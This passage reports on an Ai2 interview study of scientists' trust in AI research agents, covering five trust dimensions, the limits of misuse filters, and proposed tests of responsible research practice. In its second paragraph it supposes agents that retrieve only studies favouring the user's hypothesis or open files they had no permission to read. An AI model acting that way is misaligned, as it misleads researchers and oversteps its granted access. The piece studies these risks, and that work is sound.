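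Many scientists were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration, partly because it would give them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and developing new ideas. An ideation agent would take over developing new ideas, one of the activities they wanted more time for.

Ai2 sorted scientists' concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Filters against misuse do little for most of these. A filter does not show whether an agent overlooked a contradictory paper, retrieved only studies that favour the user's hypothesis, or opened files it had no permission to read. Some safeguards could conflict with what the scientists want. Linking sessions to detect misuse reduces privacy, and a filter that blocks an idea without explanation makes the agent less transparent.

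Ai2 notes that much of the safety work on scientific AI focuses on catastrophic risks in fields such as biology and nuclear physics. It also wants tests of whether agents follow the ordinary standards of responsible research, including physical limits such as safe temperatures and material toxicity. Such a test could catch the battery plan's use of an open bench. Ai2 proposes that scientists help write these tests and decide which tasks agents should take on.

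The sample is small and came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so it cannot show how common any opinion is. Ai2 also develops research agents. Still, the interviews suggest a loss that refusal rates cannot measure. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students, and another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person who obtained it had learned nothing. Scientists need this kind of expertise to notice that a plan is missing a fume hood, and they may have fewer chances to acquire it if they leave the planning to an agent.
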